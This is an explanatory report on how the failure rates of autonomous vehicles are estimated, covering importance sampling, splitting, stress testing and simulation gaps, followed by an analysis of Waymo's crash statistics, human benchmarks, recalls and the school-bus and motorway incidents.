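Estimating p = 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10 percent takes about 100 million runs, which produce 100 failures, give or take ten. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states the general rule that a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² runs. About a third of such estimates will be wrong by more than 10 percent. Getting within 10 percent 95 times out of 100 takes nearly four times as many runs.

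In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. 2,000 simulated runs took 26 hours on a cloud computer that costs $1.20 an hour. At that rate, 100 million runs would take 150 years of computer time and cost about $1.6 million. Many computers could share the work, but the $1.6 million would cover only one manoeuvre and one version of the software.

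### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If scenario x has probability P(x) in reality and q(x) in the simulation, a failure in it counts as

w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

instead of 1. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights over all failures, divided by n.

The car in the earlier example crashes once per million trips, because one trip in 10,000 includes a sharp cut-in on a wet road and one such cut-in in 100 ends in a crash. Suppose the tester puts such a cut-in into half of the simulated trips. One simulated trip in 200 then ends in a crash, and each crash has a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2), or 1/5,000. Multiplying 1/200 by 1/5,000 gives the original rate of one in a million, but the tester needs only 20,000 trips to see 100 crashes, instead of 100 million trips.

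Ideally, the tester would simulate only failures, in their real proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that this is impossible in practice because it requires already knowing p. They use the cross-entropy method to approach the ideal. The software runs a batch of scenarios, picks out the most dangerous one percent, shifts the sampling towards scenarios like those, and repeats.

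### Splitting, and searches that only find failures

Splitting, which needs no weights, breaks a rare failure into a series of nested events, each fairly common once the one before has happened (*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, 2025). A crash might require the gap to the next car to shrink past five successive limits and then to zero. If one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, the crash probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Whenever a run reaches a new stage, the software copies it and continues each copy with fresh random events. With 5,400 runs at each of the six stages, about 32,000 in all, the error would be 10 percent if the copies developed independently, but the real error is larger because copies share a history. Engineers also need a measure of danger that rises before the failure happens. *Adaptive Splitting of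 Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) used splitting to estimate how often a simulated car with noisy perception breaks a safety rule while changing lanes.

Other methods search for failures without estimating how often they happen. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a set of slides, distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure rate.

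| Method | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | draws scenarios as often as they occur | a failure rate |
| Importance sampling | makes dangerous scenarios more common and weights the failures | a failure rate |
| Splitting | copies runs that come closer to failure | a failure rate |
| Adaptive stress testing | trains an AI agent to cause likely failures | examples of failures |
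| Diffusion-based failure sampling | trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far | more varied examples of failures |

Warner and colleagues tried adaptive stress testing and the diffusion model on the truck. In their scenario, a car pulls into the truck's lane while the truck's software receives slightly wrong positions for the car. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, so by the rule of three the collision rate is below about 0.15 percent. In adaptive stress testing, an agent learns by trial and error which position errors lead to a collision, with a higher reward for plausible errors. After training, the agent caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. The diffusion model caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

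Neither percentage is a crash rate. Under the assumed distribution of errors, the agent's error sequences were hundreds of orders of magnitude less probable than the diffusion model's. The agent had also converged on a single pattern of failure, a common problem in such searches called mode collapse. Four of the diffusion model's nine collisions were unavoidable because the truck could not physically brake hard enough.

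Engineers can still learn a lot from such a search. Warner and colleagues sorted the agent's collisions into three typical error patterns, and the truck crashed again when they replayed these patterns, which gives a developer something definite to repair. O'Kelly and colleagues object that a search for any crash at all doesn't show how likely the crash is, so it doesn't help a developer decide what to repair first.

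### From one manoeuvre to a whole trip

O'Kelly and colleagues' 2018 experiment was an early attempt to estimate how often a complete driving system, including a neural network that steered from camera images, gets into danger. They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of a California motorway with five other vehicles. They trained the simulated drivers to imitate people in traffic videos recorded on the same road, and they counted a run as dangerous if the car came within a fraction of a second of a collision. Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling, partly by boxing the car in and speeding up the vehicles behind it by 20 percent.

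Importance sampling improved accuracy modestly. For a simpler driving system without a camera, 100,000 runs with it gave an estimate of 19.8 dangerous runs per million, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of plain runs gave 20, with a standard error of 14.1. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) later applied importance sampling to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system.

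A long trip is harder because the weights multiply. O'Kelly and colleagues described each scenario with more than 400 random quantities. Suppose there are 400, all independent and normally distributed, and the tester shifts each by a fifth of its standard deviation. The average squared weight determines how noisy the estimate can get. Each shift raises that average by 4 percent, but all 400 together multiply it by about nine million. A few runs with enormous weights can then dominate the result. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give this as the reason most tests based on importance sampling cover only short stretches of driving with few other road users. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, also found that existing versions of importance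 sampling did not scale to long sequences of decisions.

### The curse of rarity in learning

A neural network might learn which few of those quantities to change, and when, but it is hard to train because safety-critical examples are rare. Liu and Feng (2024) state this difficulty as a theorem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. A network learns by averaging, over many examples, the small change to its parameters that would improve its performance on each one. Suppose that only safety-critical examples carry useful information, and that the changes from ordinary examples average out to zero. If critical examples have probability 10⁻ʳ, then under a further simplifying assumption the variance of the average is at least 10ʳ times what it would be if the ordinary examples contributed nothing.

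Suppose one driving scene in a million is critical, and each of the others pushes the parameters by a similar amount but in a random direction. The random pushes mostly cancel, but a million of them still add up to about 1,000 times the size of the one useful push. With N scenes, the useful pushes add up to N/1,000,000 and the random ones to about √N, so the two are equal only when N reaches a trillion. Keeping only the critical scenes removes most of the noise, so a few hundred of them can be more useful than billions of ordinary ones.

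The squared relative error of an estimate from plain sampling is about 1/(np), so for a fixed n it also grows tenfold when failures become ten times rarer. Learning and estimation therefore both get harder as the system improves, because a safer car produces fewer failures to learn from and count.

The theorem depends on the assumption that ordinary data is uninformative. This is reasonable for an agent learning to provoke crashes, but less so for a car learning to drive. People usually learn to drive in under 100 hours and still cope with many emergencies they never practised. Liu and Feng accept this, and list three possible solutions: better use of rare data, better generalisation and reasoning, and making dangerous events less frequent. Picking out the rare data is also hard. Liu and Feng argued in 2022 that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near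 misses. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024), Bai, Yang and colleagues worked with a simulated walking robot and a simulated moon lander, where safe moments outnumbered critical ones by more than 10,000 to one. They first filtered out the obviously safe moments, then trained a finer classifier on the rest.

### Dense reinforcement learning

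Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated traffic around a driverless car to test it. Most of the time, the other vehicles behave as recorded human drivers do. At selected moments, a selected vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in, with a probability that a neural network has learned. Each manoeuvre has a weight, which is its probability in normal driving divided by its probability in the simulation, and the weight of a run is the product of these weights. Ordinary manoeuvres have a weight of 1, so the product stays manageable even on a long trip.

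The method is "dense" because the network trains only on critical moments, when a crash could follow within about a second. In one experiment this removed 99.3 percent of time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used every step, made no progress on the same task. When the network learned to produce estimates, its reward penalised crashes that carried large weights, because uneven weights make an estimate noisy.

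On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car crashed in 1.58 of every ten million runs with natural traffic. With the trained traffic it crashed in 3.2 of every thousand, about 20,000 times as often. The number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent fell by a smaller factor, about 2,100, from 190 million with plain sampling to 91,000 with the trained traffic. The trained traffic needed nearly 300 crashes to reach the precision that plain sampling reached with about 30, because crashes with unequal weights give a less precise estimate than the same number of equally weighted crashes.

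Feng and colleagues checked their estimate against 234 million simulations with natural traffic. The overall crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, and so did the rates for each type of crash and the distributions of impact speeds. Their method reduced the testing needed by a factor of 940 to 2,300 on other simulated highways, including 25-kilometre trips, and by a factor of about 2,400 on a busy German roundabout.

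A real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, then drove among simulated vehicles on two test tracks in Michigan. The estimate of its crash rate settled to within 30 percent after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. Plain sampling would have needed more than 20 million runs on each, which is where the reported speed-up of 100,000 times comes from. Nobody could drive that many runs to check the two estimates, so trust in them depends on the method having worked in simulation.

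The test also covers only part of what can go wrong. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that describes a driving scenario in six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. Their study deals mainly with moving objects and road geometry, so a car that brakes correctly for every cut-in but can't detect objects in fog would do well in it.

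### A confident wrong answer

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average as long as every possible failure has some chance of appearing in the simulation, but that average can be badly misleading. Suppose the car from the wet-road example has another fault. On dry roads, low sun sometimes hides a stationary vehicle from its cameras, which causes one more crash per million trips and raises the true rate to two per million. The tester doesn't know about this fault, and still puts wet-road cut-ins into half of the 20,000 simulated trips and leaves the other half ordinary.

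The 10,000 ordinary trips have only a 1 percent chance of including a low-sun crash. So in 99 tests out of 100, the tester sees about 100 cut-in crashes and reports one crash per million trips, with a standard error of 10 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2, well below the true rate of 2, and the car would pass if the acceptable rate were 1.5. In the remaining test, a low-sun crash appears with a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 101 per million. Over many repetitions the estimates average exactly 2, but hardly any single estimate is close to that. With ten times as many trips, the reported error would shrink to 3 percent, but the tester would still miss the low-sun fault nine times out of ten.

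Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that the usual checks do not reveal this error. In their example, a system fails if a normally distributed quantity is too high or too low. If the two limits lie 4.75 standard deviations either side of the mean, each kind of failure has a probability of one in a million. A sampler centred on the upper limit reaches the lower one about once in 10²¹ runs, so its estimate settles at half the true failure rate while its measured error looks acceptable. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) likewise notes that estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions. Feng and colleagues had the same problem when they let the network they were training also choose its training data. Crashes became more frequent in training, but the resulting estimate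 of the crash rate was too low.

Arief and colleagues address this by training a classifier to draw a boundary that is guaranteed to enclose every failure, then estimating the probability of everything inside it, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The guarantee requires that making a dangerous scenario more extreme in particular directions never makes it safe. Braking distance meets this condition, but pedestrian speed may not, because someone who runs fast enough crosses the road before the car arrives. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) instead estimates the failure rate directly, using 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling in one test and more than 600 times fewer for a traffic-sign classifier.

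Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove a different upper bound, which holds even if the tester has overlooked a type of failure. A fraction α of the runs comes from the region that looks dangerous and the rest from ordinary operation, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate after N runs is at most

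m + √(7.4V/N) + 8.6W/N,

where m is the estimated rate and V measures how much the weighted results vary. In the example of the two faults, W is 2 and N is 20,000, so the last term alone is almost nine in 10,000. The bound is correct, but it is over 400 times the true rate. Bringing that term down to one in a million would take 17 million runs, whereas three million plain runs without a failure would support the same claim. Targeted runs sharpen the estimate for failures the tester has thought of. Protection against the others still comes from the ordinary runs, and they are as expensive as ever.

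Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a car following another car and on a small drone, and both failed about one percent of the time. For the drone, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38 percent, compared with 1.43 percent from plain sampling and a true rate of about 1.37 percent. These failure rates are too high to show how the method performs when failures are very rare.

### The simulation gap

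All these methods estimate the failure rate inside the simulator. DNV, an assurance company that took part in Dietrich and colleagues' work, makes its guarantee in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* conditional on the simulator reflecting the real system well enough and on scenarios having realistic frequencies. The simulation gap can come from the machine's physical behaviour, its sensors or the people around it.

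Vehicle dynamics are the easiest part to measure, but one wrong number can hide collisions, as the car-following test shows. Dietrich and colleagues began with a set of speeds and distances from which a car can always stop in time if it brakes at 8 m/s². When they reduced the braking to 3 m/s², which is typical of ordinary highway driving, 0.85 percent of the starting points led to a collision. A simulator that assumed 8 m/s² would have shown no collisions. A few hours of braking tests on a track can correct an error like this. Feng and colleagues' track tests avoid it because the car's brakes, tyres and steering are real.

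Sensors are harder to model because, according to Warner and colleagues, their real errors have complicated, skewed distributions that are expensive to measure and differ between sets of hardware. They therefore assumed the largest errors that a specification would allow, with a standard deviation of two metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That works for errors in position, but the simulation did not include a sensor that misses the other vehicle completely. It also treated the error at each moment as independent of the last, which makes a run of errors look far less likely than it is. Real errors often persist, since glare that hides a car now will probably hide it a tenth of a second later. Warner and colleagues left the gap between their simulation and real trucks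 for others to explore.

Human behaviour is the hardest part of traffic to simulate. If simulated drivers cut in sharply on one trip in 20,000 when real ones do so on one in 10,000, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins is half what it should be. Engineers can check how often drivers cut in, because a million recorded trips would contain about 100 such cases, but they can't do the same for behaviour that occurs once in a hundred million trips. Recordings of human traffic also contain no driverless cars, so, as O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show how people behave around one.

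Checking a simulator's estimated crash rate directly would take the real-world driving that the simulator is meant to avoid. If the estimate is one crash per million trips, then by the rule of three, engineers would need three million real trips without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. They therefore validate parts of the simulation, such as braking distances, detection rates and how often other cars cut in, but they must still argue that the simulation as a whole is accurate. If they can put a limit on the remaining difference between the simulated and real crash rates, they can add that limit to the simulated rate.

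### Learned simulators and world models

A generative world model is a neural network trained on recordings to generate what a machine's sensors would record next, given the machine's actions. Developers can use one as a simulator without programming every street, vehicle and shadow. The camera model in Akinwande and colleagues' braking proofs is a small example, and the imitation drivers in O'Kelly and colleagues' experiment apply the same idea to behaviour.

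Learning from real recordings can narrow the gap for ordinary scenes, which are plentiful, but it helps less with dangerous ones. Liu and Feng point out that models of road users' behaviour are also subject to the curse of rarity, because the recordings contain so few emergencies. A world model's training recordings may show thousands of cars braking gently and none losing a wheel. If a tester then uses the model to simulate a lost wheel, it has to extrapolate, and a convincing video is weak evidence that the physics is right.

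To estimate a failure rate, the tester also needs to know how probable each generated scene is. Importance weights are ratios of two probabilities, and Dietrich and colleagues' method requires both to be computable, but a model that produces video does not generally supply them in a usable form. One solution is to leave the model unchanged and alter how its random inputs are sampled, since the tester knows the probabilities of those inputs. O'Kelly and colleagues did something similar when they sampled the parameters of their imitation drivers. The weights are then correct, but the result estimates how often the model would produce a crash under its usual sampling, which may differ from how often crashes happen on real roads. If the model generates too few drunk drivers, the estimate will undercount the crashes they cause.

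### Scenario lists and coverage

Many testers choose scenarios from a catalogue instead of sampling them from a probability distribution. The catalogue lists situations the machine must handle, such as a child running out between parked cars, often with a range of speeds and distances for each. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, uses a fixed set of tests. O'Kelly and colleagues say this approach worked well for designing airbags and seat belts, but consider it less effective for complex software. Arief and colleagues add that tests drawn from crash databases reflect only the crashes of human drivers. A driverless car may avoid most of those crashes but have others that a human driver would not.

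Coverage measures give the share of a catalogue, or of a space of conditions, that the tests have reached. The choice of measure matters because tests can achieve full coverage on one measure and still miss a failure. Twenty conditions with ten possible values each have far too many combinations to test them all, but only 19,000 pairs of values. A few hundred well-chosen tests can include every pair, which is 100 percent pairwise coverage. Suppose the car fails only when three conditions each take one particular value, such as a wet road, low sun and a white lorry. Those three conditions have 1,000 combinations, so 200 tests would miss at least 800 of them, even with full pairwise coverage.

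Covering every situation on a list does not show how much the list leaves out, but random sampling can give some idea. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found that the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If engineers sort 100,000 recorded trips by the most unusual situation in each, and 50 situations appear only once, then about one trip in 2,000 will involve a situation not yet on the list. To keep crashes in these new situations below one per million trips overall, the car must crash in fewer than one in 500 of those trips. Passing every test on the list does not show that the car meets this limit, because the developers have already tuned it for the listed situations.

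### Repeating a crash and comparing versions

Those who rely on simulation can accept all of this and still argue that nothing else lets them repeat a dangerous event. Engineers can't recreate the same cyclist, wet patch and van in a road test to check whether a software update helps. On a test track, they can reproduce a few such events with dummies, but slowly and at some expense.

Comparing two versions is also easier than measuring either one. Suppose the old version crashes in 100 of the 20,000 targeted trips. The new version drives exactly the same trips, avoids 45 of those crashes and has five new ones, for a total of 60. If the new version were no better, the 50 changed outcomes would split about evenly, and the chance of a result this lopsided would be about two in a billion. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing the same improvement on the road would take about 23 million trips,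 even if the testers knew the old version's crash rate exactly. The comparison also remains valid despite some errors in the simulator. If simulated drivers cut in front of the car half as often as real ones, both estimated crash rates are half what they should be, but the new version still has 40 percent fewer of these crashes.

Comparing two versions in simulation is reliable only if the simulator's errors affect both equally. A new version that relies more on its cameras may perform better in a simulation with unrealistically clean images but worse on the road. The risk of a misleading comparison grows as developers fix the failures they find in simulation. Those fixes don't address failures the simulator can't produce, so the simulated crash rate tends to fall faster than the real one. Developers can slow this divergence by testing on scenarios they never use for fixes, but those scenarios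 share the simulator's errors.

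## Reading the crash record of driverless cars

Testing on real roads avoids the gap between simulation and reality, and one company, Waymo, has now driven far enough without anyone at the wheel to measure its crash rate directly. Its record is the best available evidence of how safe an AI-controlled machine is in open traffic. But in the same period, regulators and the company found dangerous faults that were not apparent from the crash rate.

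### Three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58

Waymo's public safety data cover 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, and this was still the latest release in late November. For each type of crash, the company estimates how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It publishes rates and percentages, which imply these counts:

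| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

Three is a small count, so chance could have changed it considerably. If Waymo's true average were 8.8 serious crashes over this distance, a count of three or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. If the average were 0.62, a count of three or more would be equally unlikely. Dividing both averages by the 271.3 million miles driven gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.002 to 0.03 serious crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, so even the top of the interval is about 85 percent lower.

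The count of three could still rise. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and lists a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report by publication. But dozens of late reports would have to confirm serious injuries to bring Waymo near the human figure.

The counts include crashes that were plainly someone else's fault. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver was seriously hurt, according to a federal crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of 183, were front-to-rear collisions, and a car can do very little to avoid being hit from behind. The reduction in front-to-rear collisions was only 48 percent, compared with 96 percent for collisions between vehicles at intersections,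 which a car can do a lot to avoid.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo uses police crash records and official mileage for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not motorways, and counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so its crash rate should be compared with the crashed-vehicle rate. Using 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make a driverless fleet look almost twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as it is.

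The next step corrects for crashes that people never report. By a federal estimate, these make up 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons probably understate its cars' safety advantage slightly.

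The last step is to weight the human crash rate by location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. If the fleet's rate is 2.4, it is 50 percent lower than the human rate for the same mix of locations, but only 14 percent lower than the human average for the whole city.

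The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage is an annual average. It also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it the right comparison for asking whether Waymo reduces harm on today's roads, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo replies that their crash rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study it did with the insurer Swiss Re shows that newer cars don't explain the difference. The study compared 25 million Waymo miles with human-driven cars from recent model years and found 90 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo.

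### The record on deaths

Waymo does not publish deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would only just support a claim that Waymo is no worse than human drivers, since its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million.

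*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crash of a driverless or test vehicle in the federal crash reports it used, which ran from July 2021 to December 2024, but at least two people have died since in crashes involving a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killing someone in another vehicle. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after he hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian and a second car then struck him. The Waymo doesn't appear to have driven badly in either crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count both.

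If those were the only two by June 2026, they are weak evidence either way. A fleet with the national death rate would have two deaths or fewer over this distance 43 percent of the time. The result changes if one counts vehicles in fatal crashes instead of deaths. For human drivers in four of Waymo's cities, Teoh and colleagues report 4,895 such vehicles over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, one would expect six Waymos to have been in fatal crashes, and two or fewer would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. This looks better for Waymo, but one more death would weaken it considerably.

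Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. As with any simulation, the results may differ from what would happen on the road, and they cover only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have.

### The insurance institute's count

In work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, Teoh and colleagues removed from the driverless record the minor incidents that people would not have reported. They did this instead of correcting the police figures for human drivers.

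The study began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Excluding those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash (one car had scraped its underside on the way into a car park), plus two with incomplete descriptions, left 736. Each was then judged on whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver. Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver. The table gives crashed vehicles per million miles.

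| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure comes from two crashes in just over half a million miles. Its 95 percent interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so the figure is not evidence that Waymo did worse there. By June 2026 the company had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

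In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found 35 percent fewer crashes of all severities. The results differ mainly because the human benchmarks do. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in the San Francisco area at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Dividing their human rate by 0.68 to account for unreported crashes gives almost exactly Waymo's benchmark in Phoenix and comes nearly as close in Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it gives only 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location weighting, because their rate is an average over the whole urban area, while Waymo's cars concentrate on the city's densest streets. Against 1.87, Waymo's injury crash rate would be 64 percent lower instead of 90 percent. The weighting is fair in principle, since crowded streets are more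 dangerous for everybody, but the size of the benefit in San Francisco depends heavily on it.

Teoh and colleagues found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes across all four cities, nearly the same as Waymo's own figure of 82 percent. The agreement is partly luck, because their rates for both Waymo and human drivers are about 40 percent of the company's. Their rates are lower because they left out minor injuries that few people would report and did not correct for human underreporting.

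The injury figures also favor Waymo in one way, because 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside who could be hurt. The company answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off in its own cars were 95 percent below the benchmark. Another weakness is that deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars.

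Teoh and colleagues warn that nobody can keep reviewing crash records by hand as fleets grow. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and companies redact part or all of nearly every crash description. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large fleet expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was driving.

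### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them while children were getting on or off. These violations don't appear in the crash statistics because no car hit anyone.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a single software release. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Both features were sensible, but the combination was dangerous because the software could judge that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and should move on. Waymo knew of 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November. It finished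 updating the fleet on 17 November and recalled 3,067 cars in December.

The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No" and the car drove on, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board. A safety claim about Waymo must therefore cover both the car and its remote staff. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo may compare less badly with people than it first appears. A proper comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met, which mileage does not show.

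In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The two claims are compatible, and the inquiry has not reached a finding.

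### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone.

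Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl (*Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*). It also says that, in a computer model of the same situation, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International). An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so fast braking may have spared her a much worse injury.

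NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) investigates whether the car was cautious enough before the crash, given the children, crossing guard and double-parked cars around it. By a rough calculation, the same braking would have stopped the Waymo short of the girl if it had still been doing 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. For a given braking force, the distance needed to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between their squares. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph, as the Waymo did before hitting her, therefore takes the same distance as stopping completely from √(17² − 6²), or just under 16 mph.

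In Waymo's statistics this counts as one pedestrian injury, a category in which its cars are 93 percent below the benchmark. That low average does not rule out that the car was driving too fast for that street.

### Closed motorway lanes

Waymo's worst trouble in 2026 came on motorways, which its published comparison excludes. In June it recalled almost 4,000 cars that shared the same fault, after several drove into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026)). In November, three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another seemed to try to pass a police car that was holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company from the state's motorways because its cars kept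 entering zones with workers and equipment in them, despite earlier restrictions and corrections.

Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Burlingame incidents (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also stopped its motorway service in other states. Later that month it issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its cars, one for entering closed motorway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The closed-lane recall followed 11 such entries. Waymo had no final remedy for the problem when it filed that recall (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

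Whether the 11 entries were harmless depended on where the workers happened to be standing. Eleven may seem a small number for a fleet that drives four million miles a week, and as with other near misses, it is also far too small to show how often such an entry would end with a car hitting someone.

### One software version in every car

A mistake about the school bus rule in a Waymo software release affects every car running it, whereas one human driver's misunderstanding of the rule doesn't affect how other people drive. Waymo's recalls covered 1,212 cars in May 2025, 3,067 that December, almost 4,000 in June 2026 and 4,488 in November. In the first three recalls, an estimated 100 percent of the cars had the defect.

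A shared fault can leave the average failure rate unchanged and still make the worst day far worse. If each of 4,488 cars gets stuck on one day in a thousand, independently of the others, the city has four or five stuck cars on a typical day and more than 15 on only about one day in 50,000. If they all get stuck for the same reason, which occurs on one day in a thousand, the average is still four or five a day, but all 4,488 block the streets on the same day and no cars are stuck on the other 999, on average.

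On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through thousands of junctions by treating the dark lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm what they had detected. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stood waiting in the road, adding to the congestion, until Waymo suspended its service. Testing cars one at a time could not have revealed this problem, because staff would have answered a single request quickly on an ordinary day.

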